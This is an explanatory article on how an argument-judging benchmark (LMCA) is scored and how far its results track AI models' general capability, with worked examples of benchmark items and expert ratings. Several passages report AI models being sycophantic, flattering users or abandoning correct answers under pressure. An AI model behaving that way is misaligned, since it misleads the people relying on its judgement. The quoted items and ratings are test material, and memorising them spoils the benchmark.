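# How far AI models' scores for judging arguments track their general capability

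## Judging arguments, general capability, and why the link between them is in question

An argument-evaluation benchmark tests how closely a language model's ratings or rankings of arguments agree with those of human judges. Most language model benchmarks have an answer key, such as the correct result of a sum or a set of tests that a program must pass. Arguments about ethics or the long-run risks of AI have no such key, so human ratings are used instead. The main example is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have expanded it to 1,461 expert-rated arguments. Newer and larger models have mostly scored higher on LMCA, as they have on tests of mathematics and programming, but it is still unsettled how closely the two kinds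 of score move together, and why.

### A good critique and a bad one

Each item in LMCA pairs a position, a text that defends some claim, with a critique, an argument against that text. One position, printed in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), claims that statements about what is the case can yield a statement about what someone ought to do. David Hume observed in the 18th century that it is hard to see how they could, and many philosophers have since held that they cannot. The position's first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The conclusion is a moral obligation, though both premises seem only to describe what Aunt Dahlia believes and how reliable she is.

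The first premise only reports Aunt Dahlia's opinion. Someone who rejects morality altogether could accept that report, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. One critique in the dataset is therefore wrong to object that the premise already contains an "ought". Another critique places the problem in the second premise. For the argument to work, "all her beliefs are true" has to include the claim that whenever Aunt Dahlia thinks people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim however it is worded.

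Three experts rated both critiques from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, including an overall grade. The critique of the first premise received overall grades of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the critique of the second received 0.95, 1 and 1. A model that judges well will score the second critique far above the first. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9. Its reasoning included the point that the premise only describes a belief, but concluded that the content of the belief still brought in a hidden moral claim. Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest mistakes on the dataset and call it fairly typical, in that the model reached a wrong verdict after little reasoning.

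### Questions without an answer key

LMCA studies what it calls conceptual questions. These are roughly questions where nobody has realistic access to the true answer and there is no widely accepted way to settle the matter, but where people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Most of philosophy qualifies, including ethics, free will and consciousness. The Riemann conjecture does not, since a proof would settle it, and neither does the question of whether some chemical causes cancer. Many subjects include both conceptual and non-conceptual questions. For example, whether a set of axioms for a voting rule is consistent is a mathematical question, while which properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual one.

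The dispute behind the Aunt Dahlia example shows why a benchmark on such questions cannot simply grade conclusions. Woods and Maguire (2017), in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, call the simplest logical version of Hume's claim demonstrably false because of an argument that A. N. Prior published in 1960. Prior's argument concerns the claim "N or M", where N is moral and M is descriptive. If "N or M" is descriptive, then together with the descriptive claim "not M" it entails N, which is moral. If "N or M" is moral, then M entails it without any other premise. Either way, something descriptive entails something moral. Philosophers have responded by refining Hume's claim, and Woods and Maguire criticize two recent versions. An abstract for the AAP 2026 philosophy conference discusses an argument of the same type as Aunt Dahlia's and concludes that its validity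 depends on which theory of truth one adopts.

So a test that asked models whether an "ought" can follow from an "is" would have no defensible key. The three LMCA raters nevertheless came within 0.05 of one another on the overall grade of each critique. (Their agreement is not ground truth either. Both critiques grant that the position's argument is valid, which the conference abstract denies of its close relative on one account of truth.)

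The main reason given for rating arguments is that an argument is easier to evaluate than the conclusion it bears on, and easier still when it comes with context. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the greatest total welfare, and Bob replies that the theory breaks down when the amounts of welfare are infinite. His objection is sensible if Alice has not addressed that problem, but close to irrelevant if she has restricted her claim to finite cases. A reader can judge this without any opinion on whether utilitarianism is correct.

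Cooper and colleagues admit that they have no theoretical justification for this thesis. They observe that few large philosophical debates have ended, but that the two sides often agree on which arguments matter, and that textbooks mostly teach the arguments. In the paper's own rating sessions, people who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was right came to agree closely on how strong the critique was. One limit of the thesis is that when a position rests openly on one contentious premise and the critique just disputes that premise, the rater has to take a side on the underlying question.

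### Capability, generations, tiers and rank correlation

General capability means whatever a model has more of when it does better on many unrelated benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimates it as a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the results of many models on many tests. The statistical approach, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, comes from educational testing, where students sit different exams of varying difficulty.

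A model's generation and tier are two rougher guides to its capability. A generation is a set of models that a company releases to succeed an earlier set, so OpenAI's GPT-5 belongs to a later generation than GPT-4.1. A tier is a model's rank within its generation. Anthropic places Opus above Sonnet, and Google places Gemini Pro above Gemini Flash. A model from a later generation or a higher tier should be more capable.

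To compare a capability ranking with a ranking by judgement score, the usual tool is a rank correlation, here Spearman's rho. It runs from 1, when two orderings of the same models are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. Take four imaginary models from one company, two generations with two tiers each:

| Model | Capability rank | Judgement rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
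| New, higher tier | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New, lower tier | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Old, higher tier | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Old, lower tier | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

When there are no ties, rho = 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences and n is the number of models. Here rho is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15), or 0.8, so the correlation is still high even though the two middle models have changed places.

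With only four models, a rho of 0.8 or more would also arise by chance one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders give a rho that high. The same rho across forty models would be much stronger evidence of a link. Rho also depends only on the models' order, not on how good they are, so all four could be poor judges.

### Reasons to expect a link, and reasons to doubt it

The case for a link starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict a very large body of text. That text presumably contains both good and bad reasoning about conceptual questions, and a stronger model should learn more about how the two differ. Cooper and colleagues say that one would certainly expect more powerful base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained, to have greater philosophical ability, though drawing it out might take some effort.

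The doubts about this link concern the later stages of a model's training, much of which rewards answers that a computer can check, especially in mathematics and code. Cooper and colleagues (2026) note that models are typically worse at tasks without empirical or mathematical verification. A company could therefore raise a model's general scores substantially with training that does little to improve how well it judges arguments.

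Another worry is that training on human approval teaches models sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. This habit directly affects how models judge arguments. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested AI assistants' feedback on passages of text, including arguments, and varied only what the user said about each passage. Feedback became more positive when users said they liked or had written the text, and more negative when they said they disliked it.

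Recent models still have this problem after three years of progress. *FIGS* (2026) covers eight of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and finds them often sycophantic in conversation by default. Instructing them to put accuracy first lowered the rate for all eight, so the way a model treats a user's claims can change while the model itself stays the same.

If sycophancy grew steadily with capability, stronger models might well be worse judges; if it shrank, the worry would fade by itself. The evidence points in neither direction with any force:

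- *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plots models by release date and finds only a small, statistically insignificant rise in sycophancy since 2024.
- Across three generations of Google's Gemini, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a mean sycophancy score of 1.43, then 1.83, then 1.48. The bump in the middle is statistically reliable but small.
- *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that OpenAI's o3 gave up correct answers under pressure more often than GPT-4.1 did, 18% of the time against 13%. With six models in the whole study, this is weak evidence about capability in general.
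- Earlier work conflicts too. According to the survey of it in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one group found that larger models are more sycophantic, and another, with 17 models, found that scale strengthens resistance.

Training on human preferences does not teach models to flatter indiscriminately, either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three preference datasets and finds that people favour the more validating answer somewhat on average, but that this preference is often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

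Another reason not to rely too heavily on sycophancy is that the basic LMCA prompt lacks the cue that swayed the assistants in the 2023 experiments. It gives the model a position and a critique and asks for a rating, without mentioning who wrote either text or what the user thinks of them. A model might still rate everything too generously, but adding the same amount to every rating would not change the order of the critiques, so it would not affect a score that depends only on order. Generosity would distort the score if it were uneven, for instance if the model gave higher ratings to confident prose.

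A remaining worry is Cooper and colleagues' conjecture that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, which they regard as an essential philosophical skill. One LMCA position shows how this might happen. The position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, and should relocate households if quotas fail. The critique is a brief objection that people have a right to choose where they live, and four experts gave it overall grades from 0.13 to 0.70. A model that has learned to avoid supporting such proposals might accept any objection to this one, even a weak one.

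### Who needs the answer, and three ways to read a correlation

*Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, which announces an early release of LMCA, says the team wants AI assistants to become usable for conceptual safety research sooner, relative to the general capabilities of AI. Much of the work of reducing risks from advanced AI consists of argument about situations that nobody has yet observed, and AI help with it is most useful if it arrives before the dangerous capabilities do. If models get better at judging arguments only as their general capabilities improve, the help and the danger will arrive together, and there may be little that a separate effort can change.

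Other people need to know how far to trust a model as a judge. LMCA already uses one model to grade critiques written by another, after showing the grader a few rated examples, and describes the grades as fairly accurate. Someone setting up a similar arrangement would want to know whether it is enough to pick the model with the highest general score. If general capability only loosely tracks skill at judging arguments, that model may not be the best judge. Even if the two track each other closely, the best judge available might still make the Aunt Dahlia mistake.

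A high correlation across models could mean that LMCA measures a distinct ability to reason about arguments, one that has improved alongside mathematics and coding and that developers might train separately. It could instead mean that LMCA just measures general capability, so that a model's judgement score adds almost no information to its other scores.

The correlation could also arise mostly because both scores have risen over time. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. Cooper and colleagues (2026) report that scores on their Conceptual Reasoning Index, in which LMCA has a weight of 60%, have also risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Any two quantities that climb steadily over the same two years will correlate strongly, whatever they measure. Each of these explanations could be partly true. They are easiest to distinguish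 among models released at about the same time, where a shared rise over the years can't produce a correlation.

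## How expert ratings become a judgement score

To produce an LMCA score, people choose the texts, experts rate the critiques, and a formula compares the experts' ratings with a model's. Each of these stages affects what a correlation with general capability could mean, and changing the formula alone can reverse the order of two models.

### Where the texts come from

In their September 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on topics including AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Of the positions, 168 come from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums, 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework, and 28 from other datasets. Another 68 are mostly the work of language models, and 27 are hand-written.

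Language models wrote 478 of the critiques, about half. The team had models generate many critiques, ran its best model judges over them, and kept those on which the judges disagreed. It also kept some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. This makes the dataset harder, since it collects cases that the model judges of the time found difficult. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a report on fine-tuning a model with LMCA ratings, notes that the weak model-written critiques are therefore somewhat more likely to be ones that models overrate, but describes the effect as fairly small.

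By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings (Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 paper reports 1,458 ratings, a figure easily confused with the 2026 count of critiques. The number of critiques per position rose from about 2.2 in 2025 to 2.6 in 2026, which matters because one of the scoring formulas only compares critiques of the same position. In 2025, 163 of the 442 positions had a single critique and so contributed nothing to that formula, and many others had only bad critiques.

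### The seven dimensions

A written rubric defines both ends of the scale for each dimension:

| Dimension | A rating of 1 means | A rating of 0 means |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | The position collapses if the attacked claims are false | The attacked claims don't matter to the position |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks | It does nothing to weaken them |
| Correctness | The critique makes no false claims | Every statement in it is false |
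| Clarity | A careful reader can pin down what it argues | It is nearly impossible to tell what it argues |
| Dead weight | All of the critique is filler | None of it is |
| Single issue | It concentrates on one issue | It clearly raises several independent issues |
| Overall | It refutes the position and is otherwise high-quality | It poses no real problem, or makes no sense |

The product of centrality and strength measures how much of the position the critique refutes. If the product is 0.25, a reader who had fully believed the position would lower their confidence by a quarter. Suppose a position holds that Z is 75% likely because X and Y are independent, each is 50% likely, and either would make Z true. Disproving X would lower the probability of Z to 50%, which is a third lower. A critique that attacks only X therefore has a centrality of about 1/3, even if it completely disproves X.

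Raters often agree on the product of centrality and strength but divide it differently between the two. One LMCA position defends approval voting, where people can vote for as many candidates as they approve of, partly on the ground that voters need not think strategically. A critique describes a voter who likes A slightly more than B and hates C. She approves of both A and B, but if C has no chance of winning and B might beat A, she should vote only for A. Four experts gave this critique strengths from 0.55 to 0.94 and centralities from 0.33 to 0.50. The products ranged from 0.21 to 0.34 and the overall ratings from 0.27 to 0.35, so the experts agreed about the critique much more than their strength ratings suggest. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity between centrality and strength so common that they never score a model on either alone.

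The rubric also covers some cases in which a critique might get unearned credit. A generic complaint that the position does not justify its claims has zero strength, and so does an appeal to what most philosophers think. Adding a bad argument to a good one lowers correctness but usually does not change strength. If the position is ambiguous, raters give extra weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. They also rate as though they had never encountered any objection to the position, so familiar critiques are not marked down.

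The overall rating starts from the product of centrality and strength, and raters then adjust it for insight, precision, errors and padding. For example, good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, and a perfect refutation surrounded by unclear and mistaken prose might get only 0.5. The paper's basic prompt includes this part of the rubric almost word for word and has the model reason step by step before giving a single overall rating. It leaves out the detailed definitions of the other six dimensions, so the model has less guidance than the experts had.

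### Who rated the critiques, and how ratings changed

Almost all of the ratings that matter most come from Emery Cooper, the paper's first author and a researcher on conceptual questions, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version. Caspar Oesterheld rated 211, Alexander Kastner 130, Linh Chi Nguyen 103, Lukas Gloor 43 and Lukas Finnveden 25. By August 2026, Cooper had rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. The average number of ratings per critique had fallen from 1.53 to 1.46, although the 2025 paper had suggested having more critiques rated or checked twice.

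A short position and critique take about 5 to 15 minutes to rate. Apart from some early ratings, raters did not see the source of a critique, and they did not see one another's first ratings. When two experts gave very different ratings, they discussed the case. An expert who had overlooked something, such as a possible reading of the position, could add a new rating and record the reason. The first rating stays in the dataset.

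Emery Cooper also rechecked the cases where she disagreed most with the strongest model judges. This is a sensible way to find mistakes in her ratings, but it misses any that the models also made.

### Three formulas

The 2025 paper ranks models by what it calls the weighted pairwise ranking error. Take two critiques of the same position, and let h₁ and h₂ be the human overall ratings, with h₁ the higher. Let m₁ and m₂ be the model's ratings of the same two critiques. The loss on the pair is:

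- 0 if m₁ > m₂, so that the model prefers the same critique as the human
- (h₁ − h₂)/2 if m₁ = m₂
- h₁ − h₂ if m₁ < m₂

If a human rates two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, a model that prefers the second has a loss of 0.02, and a model that rates them equally has a loss of 0.01. If the human ratings were 0.95 and 0.05, a model that prefers the second would have a loss of 0.9. The formula averages these losses over all pairs for a position and then averages over positions, so a position with two critiques counts as much as one with ten.

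The printed formula contains a mistake. When a model rates two critiques equally, the formula sets the loss to half the difference between the model's ratings, which is always zero. A model that rated every critique 0.5 would therefore get a perfect score. The paper's worked example gives a loss of 0.01 for a tie, which shows that the formula should use half the difference between the human ratings.

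Without the weights, each reversed pair would count as one error and each tie as half an error. That version is essentially Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, which equals 1 − 2p when p is the error rate and there are no ties. Cooper and colleagues added the weights because a human preference of 0.02 may be only noise, whereas a preference of 0.9 almost certainly isn't.

Losses on this scale are small even for random ratings, which scored 0.173 in the 2025 comparison of 856 pairs. The best model, GPT-5, scored 0.080, a little under half as much. A rater that answers at random, or gives every critique the same rating, should lose on average half the gap between the human ratings, so the average gap was only about 0.35. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* still used this formula, but prompted its comparison models three times per critique and averaged the ratings, which makes the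 result less dependent on a single run.

Comparing critiques only in pairs discards a lot of information, however. It takes no account of six of the seven dimensions, of positions with a single critique, or of whether a model's 0.9 means the same as an expert's 0.9. The last of these matters to someone who wants a model to say whether a newly written critique is any good. The paper's custom weighted loss is meant for such uses. Writing Δ for the difference between the human and the model value, the loss on one critique is

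0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

If the human clarity rating is below 0.5, the loss is instead 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.5 |Δ clarity|, because an expert who could not understand a critique cannot have rated its other qualities reliably.

Claude Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia shows how the loss is calculated. Emery Cooper gave the bad critique 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality. The model gave it 0.9, 1 and 0.9 respectively, and agreed with her on the other dimensions. Its loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.73, about three times its average of 0.242 across the dataset. Under the pairwise formula, its loss would have been zero if it had given the good critique 0.95, because the two critiques would have been in the right order.

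The current public score uses neither formula. As Epoch AI describes it, the score is the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. For critiques i with human ratings hᵢ and model ratings mᵢ, whose means are h̄ and m̄, it is

100 × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² )

Random ratings score about 0 on this measure. A model scores 100 only if its ratings form a rising straight line when plotted against the experts'. Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe 100 as perfect replication of the human ratings, but the formula is slightly less strict, because a model that halved every expert rating would also score 100. The correlation also apparently pools critiques from all positions. If so, a model can score higher by correctly rating the critiques of one position as generally better than those of another.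 The pairwise formula ignores such differences between positions.

Readers comparing LMCA results across publications need to check which formula produced them. For instance, the model rankings in the 2025 paper cannot be placed on the public scale, and lower scores are better on both of the older measures.

### Why squared error misleads

Cooper and colleagues advise against comparing two sets of ratings by averaging the squared differences between them, because squared error depends heavily on how a model uses the scale.

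Suppose that every human rating is either 0 or 1, and that a model predicts the rating correctly 80% of the time. If it answers 0 or 1, its mean squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 or 0.83 instead, the error falls to about 0.16, although its judgement is no better. A model that is right 70% of the time and answers 0 or 1 has an error of 0.30. Giving every critique 0.5 would reduce that to 0.25.

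A model's prior guess, the rating it would give before reading anything, has a similar effect. If a model gives every critique the same rating c, its mean squared error is the variance of the human ratings plus (c − h̄)², where h̄ is the mean human rating. The average overall rating in LMCA is a bit over 0.3, so a model that always answered 0.6 would have an error nearly 0.09 higher than one that always answered with the average, though neither would be judging the critiques. In 2025, only a few frontier models had a lower squared error on the overall rating than a model that always answered with the average would have.

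Prior guesses can be far off in practice. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* looked at critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or below. Before any fine-tuning, the open model Qwen 3.6-27B gave the 58 model-written critiques an average score of 0.72 and the 42 human-written ones an average of 0.62. Part of this error is presumably bad judgement and part may be a prior guess that was too high, but a single squared error can't separate the two.

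The formulas can also disagree about which of two models is better. Take three critiques of one position that experts rate 0, 0.5 and 1. Imaginary model A rates them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and imaginary model B rates them 0, 0 and 1:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.147 | 0.083 | B |
| Mean absolute error | 0.333 | 0.167 | B |
| Weighted pairwise ranking error | 0 | 0.083 | A |
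| Pearson correlation × 100 | 100 | 87 | A |

Model A's scores are too high and span too little of the scale, but their order and relative spacing are correct. Model B's scores don't distinguish worthless critiques from middling ones. Model A is clearly better for choosing the best of several critiques, even though it ranks last on squared error.

This directly affects the comparison with general capability. If newer models had learned only that most critiques in such a collection are weak, their squared error would fall, and they would seem to have become better judges. The public score avoids this problem because it uses a Pearson correlation, which stays the same if a constant is added to every rating or every rating is multiplied by a positive constant. The custom weighted loss has the same problem as squared error, because absolute differences also depend on the prior guess. The 2025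 paper suggests adjusting models' ratings to resemble the human distribution before ranking them, at least for some purposes.

Another problem, which none of the three formulas fully solves, is that easy critiques can hide a model's mistakes on the informative ones. If a position has one excellent critique, rated 1, and nine worthless ones, rated about 0, only 9 of the 45 possible pairs include the excellent critique. A model that ranks it last has made the worst possible mistake, yet its weighted pairwise error for the position is only 9/45, or 0.2. With just one worthless critique, the same mistake would give an error of 1. Adding correctly marked questions to a multiple-choice test does not cause this problem.

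### How closely the experts agree

Human ratings are noisy, so even a perfect judge would not match them exactly. To measure the noise, Cooper and colleagues had experts rate the same 52 critiques, spread across 19 positions. Four experts rated all of them, a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. They first rated independently, then discussed and revised their ratings in two meetings totalling 7 to 8 hours, and also in writing. They were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument itself, not just because others disagreed.

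The table shows the custom weighted loss of each group against the average of the experts' final ratings. The ranges run from the closest expert to the most distant:

| Ratings | Critiques that everyone rated | All 52 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Experts before discussion | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Experts after discussion | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.153 | 0.169 |

On the full set, every expert was closer to the final average than GPT-5 was, even before the discussion. On the critiques that everyone rated, the most distant expert started at 0.149, almost the same as GPT-5's 0.153. The comparison also favours the experts, because the average includes each expert's own ratings but not GPT-5's. The weighted pairwise error was also lower for the experts' first ratings (0.007 to 0.024) than for GPT-5 (0.068), but this result is less reliable because the margin of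 ±0.07 includes zero.

A fairer test compares two experts' ratings of the same critiques, made before either has heard the other's reasons. Measured against Emery Cooper's first ratings, Caspar Oesterheld had a loss of 0.139 on 209 shared critiques, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. Alexander Kastner had a loss of 0.159 on 127 critiques, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5, and Linh Chi Nguyen had a loss of 0.151 on 103, compared with 0.211 for GPT-5. The experts had a lower loss each time, but not by a wide margin, and the paper concluded that the best models were starting to approach expert performance. GPT-5 was the strongest model in that comparison and is now more than a year old.

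Much of the disagreement between experts came from mistakes that a second look could fix. Emery Cooper's first ratings of the test critiques differed from the final average by 0.123. Rechecking most of them before any discussion reduced this to 0.077. She had access to the best model judges' ratings while rechecking, but felt that they helped little compared with the rechecking itself. Large disagreements about correctness often arose only because someone had made a poor rough estimate of the share of a critique's claims that were true.

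Other disagreements came from different readings of the texts, or from different standards for how much detail a refutation needs. Most of the large disagreements ended with all raters within 0.3 of each other, but three did not. In one, the raters found each other's interpretations implausible. Another concerned the critique of forced ethnic mixing in residential districts. The raters could not agree on whether anyone defending the policy would already have considered the right to choose one's home.

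The third case concerned the position that lack of money does not reduce a person's freedom, because only active interference by others can. The critique was that it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how compelling each rater found the comparison. A case like this may have no correct rating for a model to match.

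Cooper and colleagues (2026) estimate from agreement between experts that a model giving the best possible ratings would score about 85 on LMCA. If each human rating is the critique's true quality plus independent random error, a correlation of 0.85 between true quality and the ratings means that about 72% (0.85²) of the variance in the ratings reflects true quality and the other 28% is noise. If 85 is the ceiling for single ratings, a second independent rating of every critique would raise it to about 92.

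A model could in principle score above the ceiling of 85 by predicting these particular experts' errors, which it might learn to do if it trained on their ratings. A score above 85 would therefore be a warning sign of such training, rather than evidence of superhuman judgement.

### What else is in the Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI), and two tests that do not involve rating arguments make up 20% each. One is ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), which measures whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent. In a typical item, one instance of a model gives the probability of A, and another instance gives the probability of "A and B". The second probability should never be higher than the first.

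Suppose the answers are 0.6 and 0.7. Either could be reasonable on its own, but they cannot both be right. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, makes the point that many desirable properties lie in the relations between answers and cannot be found in any single one. Checking consistency is useful for conceptual questions because nobody needs to know the true probability of A. But consistent answers can still be wrong or uninformative, and a model that answered 0.5 both times would pass this item.

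Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, and an automated pipeline checked them. People then checked and approved 567, and only these count towards the index.

The other test, DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), has 407 multiple-choice questions about situations in which someone accurately predicts a model's behaviour, or in which the model interacts with near-copies of itself. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the box and a smaller prize beside it. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the box only if it predicted that you would take the box alone. Under evidential decision theory, you should take only the box, because doing so is good evidence that it contains the money. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, because your choice cannot change what is already inside.

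Philosophers still dispute which theory is right, but questions about what each theory recommends have correct answers. The index leaves out another 130 DTBench questions about a model's attitudes on such disputes. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid gambling with resources and used DTBench to measure how far the models agreed with each of the two theories. Their result is about the models' attitudes rather than how well they reason. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the capability questions, and Emery Cooper checked all of them independently.

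A perfect model should score 100 on ACCoRD and very nearly 100 on DTBench. With 85 on LMCA, the ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 91. The highest score in August 2026 was 73.6, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. DTBench has much less room for improvement, since Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of its questions correctly. Once all the leading models are near that level, DTBench, which makes up a fifth of the index, will barely distinguish between them.

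CRI scores measure all models at their maximum token limits and effort levels. When Claude Fable 5 refused a question, Opus 5 answered in its place, so Fable 5's score partly reflects Opus 5's answers.

Models with the same CRI can also have quite different abilities. A model that scores 60 on LMCA, 80 on ACCoRD and 95 on DTBench has a CRI of 71, and so does one that scores 70, 60 and 85, though the second is a considerably better judge of arguments. A correlation between the CRI and general capability could come partly from consistency or decision theory, so a claim about judging arguments has to be based on the LMCA score alone.

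## How general capability is reduced to one number

The comparison also needs a single number for each model's general capability. A plain average of benchmark scores would be misleading because models are tested on different benchmarks, and a weak model tested only on easy ones would rank too high. Epoch AI addresses this by fitting a curve that links capability to scores. Other researchers look for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best separates the models.

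### The curve behind the ECI

The ECI gives every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The score follows an S-shaped curve, rising towards 100% as capability increases and falling towards 0 as it decreases. The slope determines how quickly the score changes with capability.

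Epoch AI illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150, which is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On WeirdML, α(C − D) is therefore 0.08 × 4.6, or about 0.37, and the formula gives an expected score of 59%. On ARC-AGI, it is 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, which gives 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

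Only the scores are known, and everything else has to be estimated. If a benchmark's difficulty D and slope α were also known, a single score s would give a capability of D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α. A model with 60% on WeirdML would have an ECI of 150.5, and one with 70% would have 156.0. On ARC-AGI, the same two scores would give 147.3 and 149.4. A ten-point error in a score therefore changes the capability estimate much more on WeirdML, which has the shallower slope. Other things being equal, benchmarks with steeper slopes have more influence on the fit.

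A model's scores on different benchmarks usually imply somewhat different capabilities, and the fitted value is a compromise between them. The fit estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, along with a noise level for each benchmark. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each quantity, and the published ECI is the average of that range. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not a model's release date, developer or training compute. It can compare two models that share no benchmarks, as long as other models connect them.

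The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). They assume that a model's score rises roughly in line with its capability, except where the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy. An S-shaped curve is a smooth version of this relationship. They say that a single number cannot really capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose one for simplicity.

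The units are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places the others relative to them. On the scale Ho and colleagues used, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65.

Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales scores on multiple-choice benchmarks so that random guessing scores zero, and corrects for known errors in a benchmark's answers. It uses each model's best result across settings such as thinking effort. This makes its scores easier to compare with LMCA's published scores, which also come from each model's maximum settings.

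### The first principal component

Principal component analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Each column is usually rescaled to have the same average and spread. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first.

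The first component's share of the variance measures how close the table is to having a single dimension. If every pair of k benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. When r is 0.5, the first component has 63% of the variance with four benchmarks but 51% with forty. So a study with a handful of benchmarks tends to report a more dominant first component than a study with dozens, even if the benchmarks are equally correlated.

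Principal component analysis requires a score for every model on every benchmark, but most models have never been run on most benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. It first converted each score s to ln(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. It then filled each gap with an average of the scores of the five models whose other results were most similar, giving closer matches more weight.

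In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. To predict the rest, they assigned two numbers to each model and two to each benchmark, chosen to reproduce the known scores. When they tested the method by hiding known scores and predicting them, the median error was 4.6 percentage points.

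A filled-in score is estimated from the general pattern, so it reflects little of what is distinctive about that model. Filling many gaps therefore tends to make a table look simpler than it is. The ECI avoids this because its fit skips missing scores.

Some studies use factor analysis instead of principal component analysis. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that factor analysis separates the variance that benchmarks share from the variance specific to each one. Principal component analysis does not separate the two, so shares of variance from the two methods are only roughly comparable.

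### How far one number goes

In Epoch AI's analysis, the first component captured about half the variance. With 30 unrelated benchmarks, an average component would capture about 3%. The weights were all positive and fairly similar. Among the benchmarks with most of the total weight, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics.

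Models' rankings on different benchmarks also mostly agree. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (One paragraph of the analysis swaps the last two figures, but its summary and Epoch AI's newsletter give them in this order.) A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark nearly as well as its rank on another coding benchmark. Part of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart.

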